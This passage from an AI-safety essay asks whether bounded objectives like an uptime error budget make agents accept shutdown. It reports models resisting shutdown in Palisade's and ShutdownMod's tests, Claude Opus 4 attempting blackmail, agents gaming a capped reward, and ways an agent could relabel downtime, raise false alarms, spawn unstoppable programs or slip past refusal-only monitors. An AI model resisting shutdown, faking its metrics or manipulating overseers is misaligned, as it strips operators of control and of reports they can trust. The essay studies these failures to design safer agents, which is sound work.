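Suppose the game's agent has to keep expected downtime for the month to 43.2 minutes or less. It could let the engineers take over, with 34 minutes of expected downtime, or block the handover, with 10 minutes. Both plans meet the constraint, so the 24-minute difference doesn't affect the choice. If the safety criterion is to interfere as little as possible with other people's control of the system, the agent lets the engineers take over.

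This supplies the tie-breaking rule that a bounded target lacks, so it answers the part of Turner and Tadepalli's argument that depends on a random choice. It also answers Bostrom, because a constraint on expected downtime doesn't reward extra certainty. Armstrong's objection remains unless the safety criteria count creating a maximiser as a serious side effect. Much of the safety comes from something other than the uptime target, just as much of a quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution.

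The order of the two steps matters for permanent shutdown. If the owners close the game for good early in the month, no plan that includes the closure meets the constraint, so the agent would rule out compliance before applying the safety criteria. Applying the criteria first would avoid this, but then uptime would no longer be a requirement.

### Limits on effort and time

A penalty for effort would deal with endless checking more directly. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for success and loses 0.05 points for the effort of each tenfold cut in the risk of failure. Raising the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent gains 0.9 points on average, and the next step gains 0.09, so both are worthwhile. A third step would gain only 0.009 points, less than the penalty, so the agent stops at 99.99 percent. Google's argument against adding nines to a service's availability works the same way.

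But resisting shutdown may take very little work. If disabling the switch takes one command, a penalty on work high enough to prevent it would also prevent most repairs. Bostrom suggests a penalty on strategies with excessively wide-ranging effects, which could be large even for a single command if that command took control away from people. Designers would then have to define such effects well enough for the agent to recognise them. The penalty on work would also have to cover work done by any program the agent created, or Armstrong's satisficer could delegate to one.

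A time limit is the natural answer to a target that renews. An agent that cares only about June has no use for checks or investments once the month is over. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* (2020) proposes a stricter version. Its Boxed Myopic AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and seeks reward only within the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. In the limit, the agent is indifferent to gaining power in the outside world.

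An agent cannot repair live servers from a sealed room, and one with an uptime target for June still has the whole month in which to resist shutdown. Shorter periods reduce what an agent can gain from long-term plans, but they also shrink the downtime budget. A 99.9 percent target allows only 1.44 minutes of downtime a day, so a five-minute shutdown would make an agent miss a daily target. Engineers would have to limit how far ahead the agent plans without shortening the period over which they measure uptime.

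Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down willingly in tests would still do so in a slightly different setting. They assume that every near-optimal strategy in the first setting reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average. They show that in a sufficiently similar setting, strategies close enough to optimal reach it in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, unless the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. For an uptime agent, such a state might be a stopped process that a scheduled task later restarts. The guarantee applies only to an agent that already heads for shutdown, for instance because it heavily discounts the future, so an agent that is merely indifferent to shutdown wouldn't qualify.

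### Whether a request changes the agent's mind

Thorstad doubts that anyone has yet shown that an AI is likely to resist shutdown where it would matter most. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* focuses on requests to stop an AI that would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would badly hinder many goals. For example, an agent that cared only about the game's uptime would still need power stations and people to maintain them.

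Thorstad's main point is that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog picks up something foul on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem compares the outcomes of staying on and being off, but doesn't include a request from people. An agent that cares about human wishes might prefer to continue if nobody objects and to stop if someone does. The request is also evidence, since people who urgently want to switch an AI off have probably noticed a danger.

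If this is right, it weakens all four objections, because each depends on the agent having no other goal that would make it give way. It does not make a bounded target any safer in an agent that has only that target. If the game's agent treats 99.9 percent as a rough statement of what its owners want, it can learn more about their wishes from a shutdown order. An agent that wants only 99.9 percent might learn from the order that its repairs are causing outages, but the owners' reasons for closing a healthy game are irrelevant to it. Clark's case for expecting resistance covers only this second kind of agent, and Clark accepts that an agent unsure of its objective would, under certain conditions, prefer to defer. How common each kind will be is an open question.

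Thorstad also warns that designers may give up too much for protection. Thornley and colleagues train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one small test world, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer run gives it time to collect both coins. A standard agent learns to press the button, but theirs presses it about half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. A bounded uptime target loses less in this way, since the agent gives up only uptime beyond the level its owners asked for.

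Even an agent that never defies an order can become harder to switch off. Clark lists making itself indispensable as one way an agent could reduce the chance of an override. People could come to depend on an agent that repairs outages without the agent intending it, much as Google's teams came to depend on Chubby. If the game's engineers got out of practice and needed 22 minutes instead of 17 to fix each of the month's two outages, handing the game back to them would mean 44 minutes of downtime, just over the budget.

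## What experiments on AI systems show

The theoretical objections to a bounded target concern agents that reliably do whatever best serves their goal, but trained AI systems often don't. Some researchers have tested whether a limit on reward restrains a system that learns. Others, in largely separate work, have tested whether language models let people switch them off.

### A capped reward that agents could refill

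In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a simple computer game. In the main task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward than expected. Reaching the goal quickly earns nearly 1 point, and failing earns nothing.

Beginners rarely reach the goal by luck, so Metoyer added a second reward to help them. The agent has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the matching event relieves it. Metoyer adds up the squares of the needs to get a single figure, *D*, and rewards the agent for reducing it:

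*D* = (need 1)² + (need 2)² + (need 3)² = 0.75 at the start

reward for a step = *D* before the step − *D* after it

Suppose the agent reduces *D* from 0.75 to 0.25, earning 0.5. The needs then grow until *D* is 0.35, and the agent loses 0.1. It then reduces *D* to zero and earns 0.35, for a total of 0.75. However often the needs rise and fall, the agent's total is *D* at the start minus *D* at the end, so it cannot earn more than 0.75 per episode from this reward.

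Metoyer then changed an action that was otherwise useless for the task so that it reset all three needs to zero without penalty.

| Task | Runs solved without the reset action | Runs solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and reach a goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Unlock a door and pick up a ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Each run trained a new agent for two million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end. All nine failures without the reset action came from one setting in which the needs grew quickly. In the main task, agents with no second reward solved 11 of 20 runs, more than agents that could fill their satisfaction signal by themselves.

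### Why the agents failed

The agents gave up the task even though solving it would have earned them more reward than only resetting their needs. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer calculated returns for 200 layouts of each task, counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, and found that the best routes to the goal, which included one or two resets, yielded at least 1.46. The trained agents earned only about 0.7 in the first task.

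The agents had not learned to overuse the reset action either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset less often than an agent choosing at random would. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An agent that acts at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which probably keeps its needs low enough to earn most of the 0.75. It then has little to gain from choosing better actions, apart from the reward for reaching the goal, which it gets too rarely to learn from.

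Charging for the reset solved the problem:

| Cost of each reset | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 agents to solve the task at a cost of 0.1. A rough calculation helps explain why that cost was enough. Each need grew by 1/160 per step in these runs, so if nothing else relieves them, *D* reaches 3 × (*n*/160)² by *n* steps after a reset. Another reset becomes worthwhile after about 10 steps at a cost of 0.01, and after about 30 at a cost of 0.1. The shortest solutions took 9 to 26 steps, so at the higher cost an agent could reach the goal before a second reset was worthwhile.

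If an uptime agent can edit its service level indicator, it could do something similar by relabeling the multiplayer game's failed requests as successes instead of repairing the service. A bounded target doesn't prevent this, because a few false entries are enough to meet it. Metoyer's agents also had a reward for reaching the goal, which they couldn't fake with the reset. The uptime agent's case is worse if the measured figure is its only reward, because editing the figure then earns as much as a repair and may be easier. Penalizing edits works only if somebody notices them, so the game's engineers would need a second measurement that the agent can't change.

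Metoyer used one learning algorithm and two small tasks. The agents' near-random behaviour might also depend on a training setting that encourages variety, which Metoyer left unchanged. Of the study's 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, and Metoyer reports all of them. The results show that capping a reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended task, but they can't show how often such failures occur in larger systems.

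### Holding a quantity at a set level

A bounded target also requires an agent to recognise when it has enough. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tests this on a small map with food and drink. In one version more food is always better, while in others the agent loses points if its food or drink level is too low or too high.

| Agent | As much food as possible | Food at a set level | Food and drink at set levels |
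|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN, best of three versions | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO, best of three versions | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and PPO are standard learning algorithms (Metoyer used PPO), and GPT-4o mini is a small OpenAI language model. DQN and GPT-4o mini gathered food almost perfectly when there was no limit, but did no better than random actions when they had to stop at the right level. The task was possible, since a few handwritten rules were enough to solve it. When the map stayed the same, the best version of DQN improved to −72.91, still far below the score of the handwritten rules. GPT-4o mini's scores come from a single trial per test.

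Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on a task with no map. Each model had to keep a number within 10 of its target. On each turn, the model chose how much to consume, which raised the number, and the number then changed randomly by between −5 and +3. The model earned one point per unit consumed, but when the number was outside the permitted range, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance from the target. Each model had ten trials of 100 turns.

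Both models mostly succeeded with one target, but with two independent targets, both sometimes drove one number far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers in range for about 40 turns, then pushed one more than 200 above its target. In another, it consumed more and more, reaching 325 units on turn 99. On that turn, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting, so it wasn't exploiting a loophole in the scoring.

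Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may copy the pattern of their recent answers, or revert to maximising when they are uncertain. They don't report how often the failures occurred, and both models are now old. Still, an agent running the game would have several targets, for speed, correctness and availability. A short test could easily miss a failure that starts after 40 good turns.

### Palisade Research's shutdown tests

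None of those agents faced shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, an independent lab, began testing whether language models accept it. Palisade had the models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if the model still answered later problems.

In early tests, OpenAI's o3 got around shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not instructed to comply, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026). When instructed to "allow yourself to be shut down", it still got around shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. With that instruction, two other OpenAI models resisted or tried to resist, o4-mini in 1 of 100 runs and Codex mini in 12, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

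Thorstad summarises a larger version of the experiment with thirteen models. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

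The models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that normally outrank a user's message. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, concludes from this that a model treats even a firm instruction as one consideration among others. Palisade also tested a robot in December 2025 and, according to Chin, found some resistance.

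Thorstad gives several reasons not to generalise from the maths test. Continuing to work did no serious harm, the test covered only one kind of task, and once the instruction was clear, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

### Survival or an unfinished task

A rival explanation is that the models were simply trying to finish their work. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's test. The model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task, and its resistance disappeared when the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority.

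Thorstad adds that the same team got three leading models to stop resisting shutdown by explaining how to comply. Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system also stopped the resistance. A model trying to save itself should have resisted more. But Palisade found that models did resist more when told they would never run again, so the evidence for a survival motive is mixed.

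The dispute matters less for an uptime agent than it might seem. A language model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves like Omohundro's chess robot, whether or not it has a survival motive. The list of problems was finite, so the models were resisting shutdown for a goal they could have completed. An uptime agent with a bounded target is in a similar position when a shutdown would make it miss the target.

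### Newer models and verified orders

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment. They inserted a stop request into recorded sessions of AI agents doing programming work, then asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. They tested seven models on 150 sessions, using six wordings of the request at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests.

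The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (where agents type commands into a computer), and 1.4 percent on real developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid a stop request in a data file, which the agent was supposed to ignore. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

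| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

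Some apparent resistance was probably reasonable suspicion, since Fable 5 always complied here when it could check the signature. But suspicion doesn't explain all of it, because 61 percent of the failures to comply in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In 18.5 percent of all failures in those sessions, the agent was only confused, since it agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action.

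In 12 to 26 percent of failures, depending on the set of sessions, agents said that the task came first. Kimi took a warning about its computing budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three sets, agents complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled and their changes wouldn't be used. This fits the idea that an agent stops more easily when it has nothing left to gain by continuing. But the requests also differed in other ways, and one from a human overseer worked almost as well in the developers' sessions.

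*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents stop a multi-stage analysis when an earlier stage has failed. Even when the instructions accepted a justified stop as completing the task, 12 of 13 agents stopped correctly less than half the time, so pressure to finish can't fully explain the failures. Stating a rule about when to stop raised one DeepSeek model's score by 25 points, but made another model, Astra, stop much more often when it should have continued. Nobody was trying to switch these agents off, so the failures may reflect poor judgement more than resistance to shutdown.

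Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an agent that discourages people from ordering a shutdown. Anthropic tested something closer to this in 2025 using a fictional company, where a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail the executive. Chin reports that Anthropic later reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that more recent Claude models score at or near zero. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, however, and Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning.

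### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether bounding an uptime goal, with everything else held fixed, changes whether an agent accepts shutdown. Metoyer and Pihlakas gave agents bounded rewards but didn't try to switch them off. Pihlakas plans to test whether agents tolerate interruptions and changes to their goals. Palisade tried to stop agents, as did Biyani and colleagues, but neither compared bounded goals with unbounded ones.

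Researchers could run the experiment on a simulated version of the multiplayer game. Two groups of agents, identical except for their instructions, would maintain it for a simulated 30 days. Researchers would tell one group that every extra minute of uptime is valuable, and the other that uptime above 99.9 percent adds no value. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a similar method, changing a temperature controller's priorities only through the wording of its prompt. The authorised operator would then order the agent and the game to shut down, signing the order so that the agent could verify it.

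The researchers would also have to vary the remaining budget and the length of the shutdown. If the bound itself makes agents easier to switch off, the capped group should comply more than the uncapped group with a 30-minute shutdown that fits within the budget. The groups should hardly differ when the budget is already spent or the shutdown lasts 20 days, because a shutdown then means almost the same loss under either goal. If the capped group complied more in every case, its gentler wording would be the likelier explanation.

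Before giving any shutdown order, the researchers should check that the agents have adopted the goals in their instructions. They could offer an expensive spare server that raises availability from 99.95 to 99.99 percent. An agent that maximises uptime should buy it, and an agent with a capped target should not. Given the BioBlue results, the researchers should repeat the offer late in the month. Given Metoyer's, they should keep a separate record of downtime that the agents can't edit. They should also watch for agents trying to delay or discourage the order before anyone gives it.

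The size of the experiment would depend on which models were tested. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a fall in resistance from 4 to 2 percent would take about 1,100 independent runs in each group, while detecting a fall from 48 to 24 percent would take about 60. Several leading models now disobey a verified order less than 1 percent of the time, so the researchers would learn more from models that still resist fairly often, or from a harder test.

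## Building authorised shutdown into the target

A bounded uptime target makes shutdown acceptable only if the interruption fits within the remaining error budget. Designers could allow for longer shutdowns by changing what counts towards the target. Google left scheduled maintenance of its Ads Frontend out of its availability figures, and the multiplayer game's designers could likewise leave out every authorised shutdown.

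### Leaving shutdown out of the count

The method of exclusion matters. Suppose the game has had 20 minutes of ordinary downtime by day 10 of a 30-day month, when its owners close it for good. The designers could calculate availability over those 10 days only:

(14,400 − 20) / 14,400 = 99.86%

This misses the target of 99.9 percent. If the game had stayed open without further outages, the same 20 minutes of downtime would have given 99.95 percent over the month, so the closure still leaves the agent worse off. The designers could instead keep the full month's budget of 43.2 minutes and count only unauthorised downtime against it. The agent would then have used 20 minutes and would meet its target, however long the shutdown lasts. Even an agent that wants to minimise counted downtime would lose nothing by accepting the shutdown.

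It may gain, though, because no ordinary outage can count against it while it is off. As in the earlier example, suppose the agent expects an average of 3 more minutes of ordinary downtime this month. The table shows the success-or-failure agent's chance of meeting its target if engineers switch off both the agent and the game for the rest of the month.

| Ordinary downtime so far | Stays on | Off, shutdown counted | Off, shutdown excluded |
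|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Almost 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 35 minutes | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| 40 minutes | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| 42 minutes | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 45 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With plenty of budget left, the agent gains almost nothing by being off. After 42 minutes of counted downtime, being off raises its chance of meeting the target by 67 percentage points, so it has a strong reason to get itself switched off. An agent that minimised counted downtime would always save the 3 minutes it expected to lose by being off. The bound therefore removes most of the incentive to seek shutdown until the budget runs low.

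An agent that openly asks for shutdown when it is doing badly may not be a problem. Thorstad drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, since encouraging people to stop it could be desirable if its actions would lead to catastrophe. The danger is that the agent may dishonestly get bad periods classed as authorised. After 45 minutes of downtime in a month, a shutdown no longer helps the agent meet its target, but relabelling 10 of those minutes as authorised would. The agent could also raise a false security alarm two minutes into a 40-minute outage, so that engineers order a shutdown and the other 38 minutes don't count.

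Banning backdated maintenance windows would prevent the relabelling but not the false alarm. The designers could also count any shutdown that begins during an outage as downtime. But people are most likely to want to shut an agent down when something is going wrong, and this rule would give the agent a reason to resist.

### Compensating the agent exactly

A more careful design would score a shutdown the same as the result the agent expected from staying on, so that the agent would neither gain nor lose by being shut down. For the agent that minimises counted downtime, a shutdown would count as 3 minutes of downtime. For the success-or-failure agent at 40 minutes, it would count as 66 percent of a success.

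Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, called utility indifference, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out its consequences in a simple model. The agent acts, people press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. *U*<sub>N</sub> is the value of the outcome by the agent's normal goal, and *U*<sub>S</sub> is its value by a goal that rewards shutting down properly:

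value if nobody presses the button = *U*<sub>N</sub>

value if somebody does = *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*

*f* = expected *U*<sub>N</sub> without a press − expected *U*<sub>S</sub> with one

The correction *f* depends on the agent's first action and offsets whatever the agent would lose or gain by shutting down. Without it, the agent would have a reason to prevent a button press if the reward for shutdown were too small, or to cause one if the reward were too large. Soares and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the agent shuts down when told to and won't sacrifice any of its normal goal merely to change the probability of a press.

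The same result creates a problem, because until the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it never will be. Suppose the game's agent writes a separate program to restart crashed servers, and making that program obey shutdown orders would add one second of downtime a month. The agent won't accept the extra second, however heavily *U*<sub>S</sub> penalises a program that nobody can stop. After engineers switch the agent off, the program may keep restarting the game.

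The other known fault resembles the false alarm. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The agent can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which raises the expected value without a press to 10. The compensation for a press rises to match, so the agent builds the arm.

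The game's agent could do the same at 40 minutes of downtime. If it arranged to be shut down whenever its budget was about to run out, every month without a shutdown would be a success, and it would also get full credit for the months with one. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing damage in bad months so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they consider the unstoppable program a harder problem.

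Later work has clarified when indifference helps. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), compensation based only on what the agent expects once it faces the button can leave it with a reason to avoid that situation, or to turn itself into an agent with no button. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can work, provided that people stay vigilant and can still stop the agent and any agents it has created, whatever it did earlier. These conditions assume that much of the problem with the restart program is already solved.

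*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a newer method that applies to any goal. It trains an agent to act as if it could reject a shutdown request without losing anything, but to accept the request when it comes. The agent so trained has no reason to try to prevent requests. The method needs an extension to cover other agents that the agent creates.

### Control of the measure and the switch

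Engineers can prevent some of this manipulation by giving the agent no way to change the target, the monitoring, the downtime records or the list of authorised shutdowns, and by operating the shutdown switch from machines it doesn't control. The agent then can't relabel an outage or disable the switch, though it may still be able to mislead the people in charge.

Signing shutdown orders helps an agent recognise fake ones, but engineers can't rely on the agent's reply to tell whether it is complying. In 385 of the 502 failures to comply in tests that Biyani and colleagues ran without a signature check, the agent kept working without registering a refusal or a postponement. A monitor that looked only for refusals would therefore have missed most of the failures.

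Outside controls limit what an agent can do but don't change its incentives. The agent can still exaggerate a danger if it gains from an authorised shutdown, or play the danger down if it loses from one. Soares and colleagues compare adding restraints to such an agent with adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They think designers should avoid building a system that searches for ways around its restraints, even if the designers expect the search to fail. This is a good reason to improve the goal as well, though it does little to justify letting today's agents edit their own records.

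The people in charge also need the authority and the means to act. *The Law of Stop* examines 1,213 incidents of AI harm and finds that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical. Only seven of forty governance instruments contain binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully specifies when a system may restart.

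### Lower uptime targets for powerful AI

People may also hesitate to stop an AI because they need it to be available. In *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that they should plan to need it less. AI companies try to keep access to their best models above 99.9 percent. If they kept that target for dangerously powerful AI, they could tolerate very few false alarms from their monitoring. A single alarm that paused the AI for four hours would use more than five times the monthly downtime budget. At 90 percent, the budget is 72 hours, enough for 18 such alarms.

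Greenblatt thinks the most important and dangerous uses, such as AI safety research, could tolerate about 10 percent downtime. If the AI were unavailable on one random day every week, research output would fall by about a seventh, probably a little less because people could rearrange the work. One day off a week is 86 percent availability, less than one nine.

Operators could use some of the downtime for shutdown drills, which would test the procedure and reveal unknown dependencies on the AI. Greenblatt compares these drills to scheduled brownouts, and Google's planned outages of Chubby had the same purpose.

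A commenter on the post replies that everyday tools built on AI should still aim for four or five nines, because a short interruption can block a lot of valuable work. This is compatible with Greenblatt's argument, which covers only certain uses, but only if companies can stop one use without stopping the rest, and they can't always do that. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as *The Law of Stop* recounts. It finished restoring access 19 days later. That is about half the downtime a 90 percent target allows in a year, and 52 times what a 99.9 percent target allows.

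The game's engineers have an easier choice, because the agent and the game can have different targets. Suppose they switch the agent off for three days a month and keep the game running themselves. Of the game's usual two outages a month, an average of 0.2 fall within those three days, and the engineers take 17 minutes over each repair instead of 5:

extra downtime = 0.2 × (17 − 5) = 2.4 minutes

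The game's monthly downtime rises from 10 minutes to 12.4, well within its budget of 43.2, even though the agent is available only 90 percent of the time. The engineers also stay in practice. If the AI itself is the service, as with a chatbot, this arrangement needs a substitute that can answer customers.

Greenblatt's argument is mostly about people's incentives, since a looser target does little to make an agent accept permanent shutdown.

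### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work when it can't achieve the first. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can do. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, the inner one is deliberately weaker, and a shutdown button lies between them.

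Any ability that would worry the designers should also give the AI a quick way to reach its shutdown button. For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. If the AI ever gained unrestricted access to the web, it would visit the site and shut down. A less capable AI can't reach the button, so it continues its assigned work.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had already proposed AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, with dangerous abilities acting as tripwires. Gunter and colleagues note that a shutdown-seeking AI is fairly safe but not very useful, since it stops instead of working. This is why Conitzer's button has to be out of reach at first.

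The main objection is that the AI may do harm to get itself switched off. It might manipulate or threaten people, or create other AIs to make sure it stays off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can solve the manipulation problem. Conitzer wants the button to be the AI's easiest route to shutdown and would also instruct the AI to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, but acknowledges that such an instruction is hard to specify.

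The owners may also undermine the design by strengthening the inner sandbox each time the AI shuts itself down, to get more work out of it. Conitzer's informal proof of safety assumes that they stop building stronger AI after the first such shutdown, and that they test an AI able to reach the button before they create a dangerous one. The AI could also work well for years and then find the button after people had come to depend on it. Regular shutdown drills would reduce that risk.

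Conitzer's proposal can be combined with other safety methods, so the secondary goal could be 99.9 percent uptime. But an agent that manages live servers can probably already visit a website, so it would switch itself off on its first day. The design better suits an AI that only answers questions. In another version, people promise to shut the AI down if it does a reasonable job, which they could define as staying within the error budget for a month. They would then have to restart an agent every month.

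### No preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents with preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends at shutdown. Such an agent would prefer 30 days with 10 minutes of downtime to 30 days with 20 minutes. It would have no preference between either of those and a run that ends on day 10. Under utility indifference, the designers have to keep recalculating the compensation as the agent's prospects change. Thornley's proposal avoids this because no improvement to the longer run makes the agent prefer it to the shorter one.

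By "no preference" Thornley means that the agent chooses at random, which might suggest that it would resist shutdown half the time. But in the real world an agent rarely chooses how long it will run. It can only change the odds, and an agent with no preference between two lengths won't pay to make one of them likelier. Thornley's example is an agent that values paperclips:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down later | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
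|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

A maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown.

The main objection, from Thorstad, is that such agents give up a lot by ignoring the benefits of a longer run. Thornley argues that they can still invest for the future, but concedes that they can be reckless. One of them would steal $2 rather than earn $1 honestly, even if the theft made it 99 percent likely to be switched off before it could earn another $100. People could then retrain it, since it wouldn't resist. Retraining is a good answer to small thefts, but it doesn't undo a leak of players' private messages. These agents can also arrange in advance to resist shutdown after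 good news, much like the agent with the coin, though Thornley expects such arrangements to require sacrifices and to be rare.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to train this behaviour by giving agents less reward for repeating a run length and not letting them remember their earlier choices. On small grids they hadn't seen before, agents trained with two learning algorithms scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for usefulness and for choosing evenly between lengths. A language model that picked from five written options scored 1.0 and 0.96 on the same measures. The grid agents were 11 and 18 percent more useful than conventionally trained ones. But the usefulness score compares an agent's result only with the best result for the length it chose, so it leaves out the loss that Thorstad describes.

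Thornley's proposal fits well with an error budget. It defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so the agent still has a reason to prevent crashes and network faults. The error budget could allow for those faults and for short pauses for drills and updates, while the agent's lack of preference between run lengths would let it accept permanent shutdown.

The combination has one weakness. Thornley's guarantee holds only if the agent must give up something it values to resist shutdown. A maximiser nearly always has a better use for the effort, but an agent that is certain to meet a bounded target may not, because extra uptime is worth nothing to it. It would then have no reason to prefer resisting or complying, and might choose at random. Even a weak aversion to resisting shutdown, which Thornley already suggests training for other cases, would give it a reason to comply.
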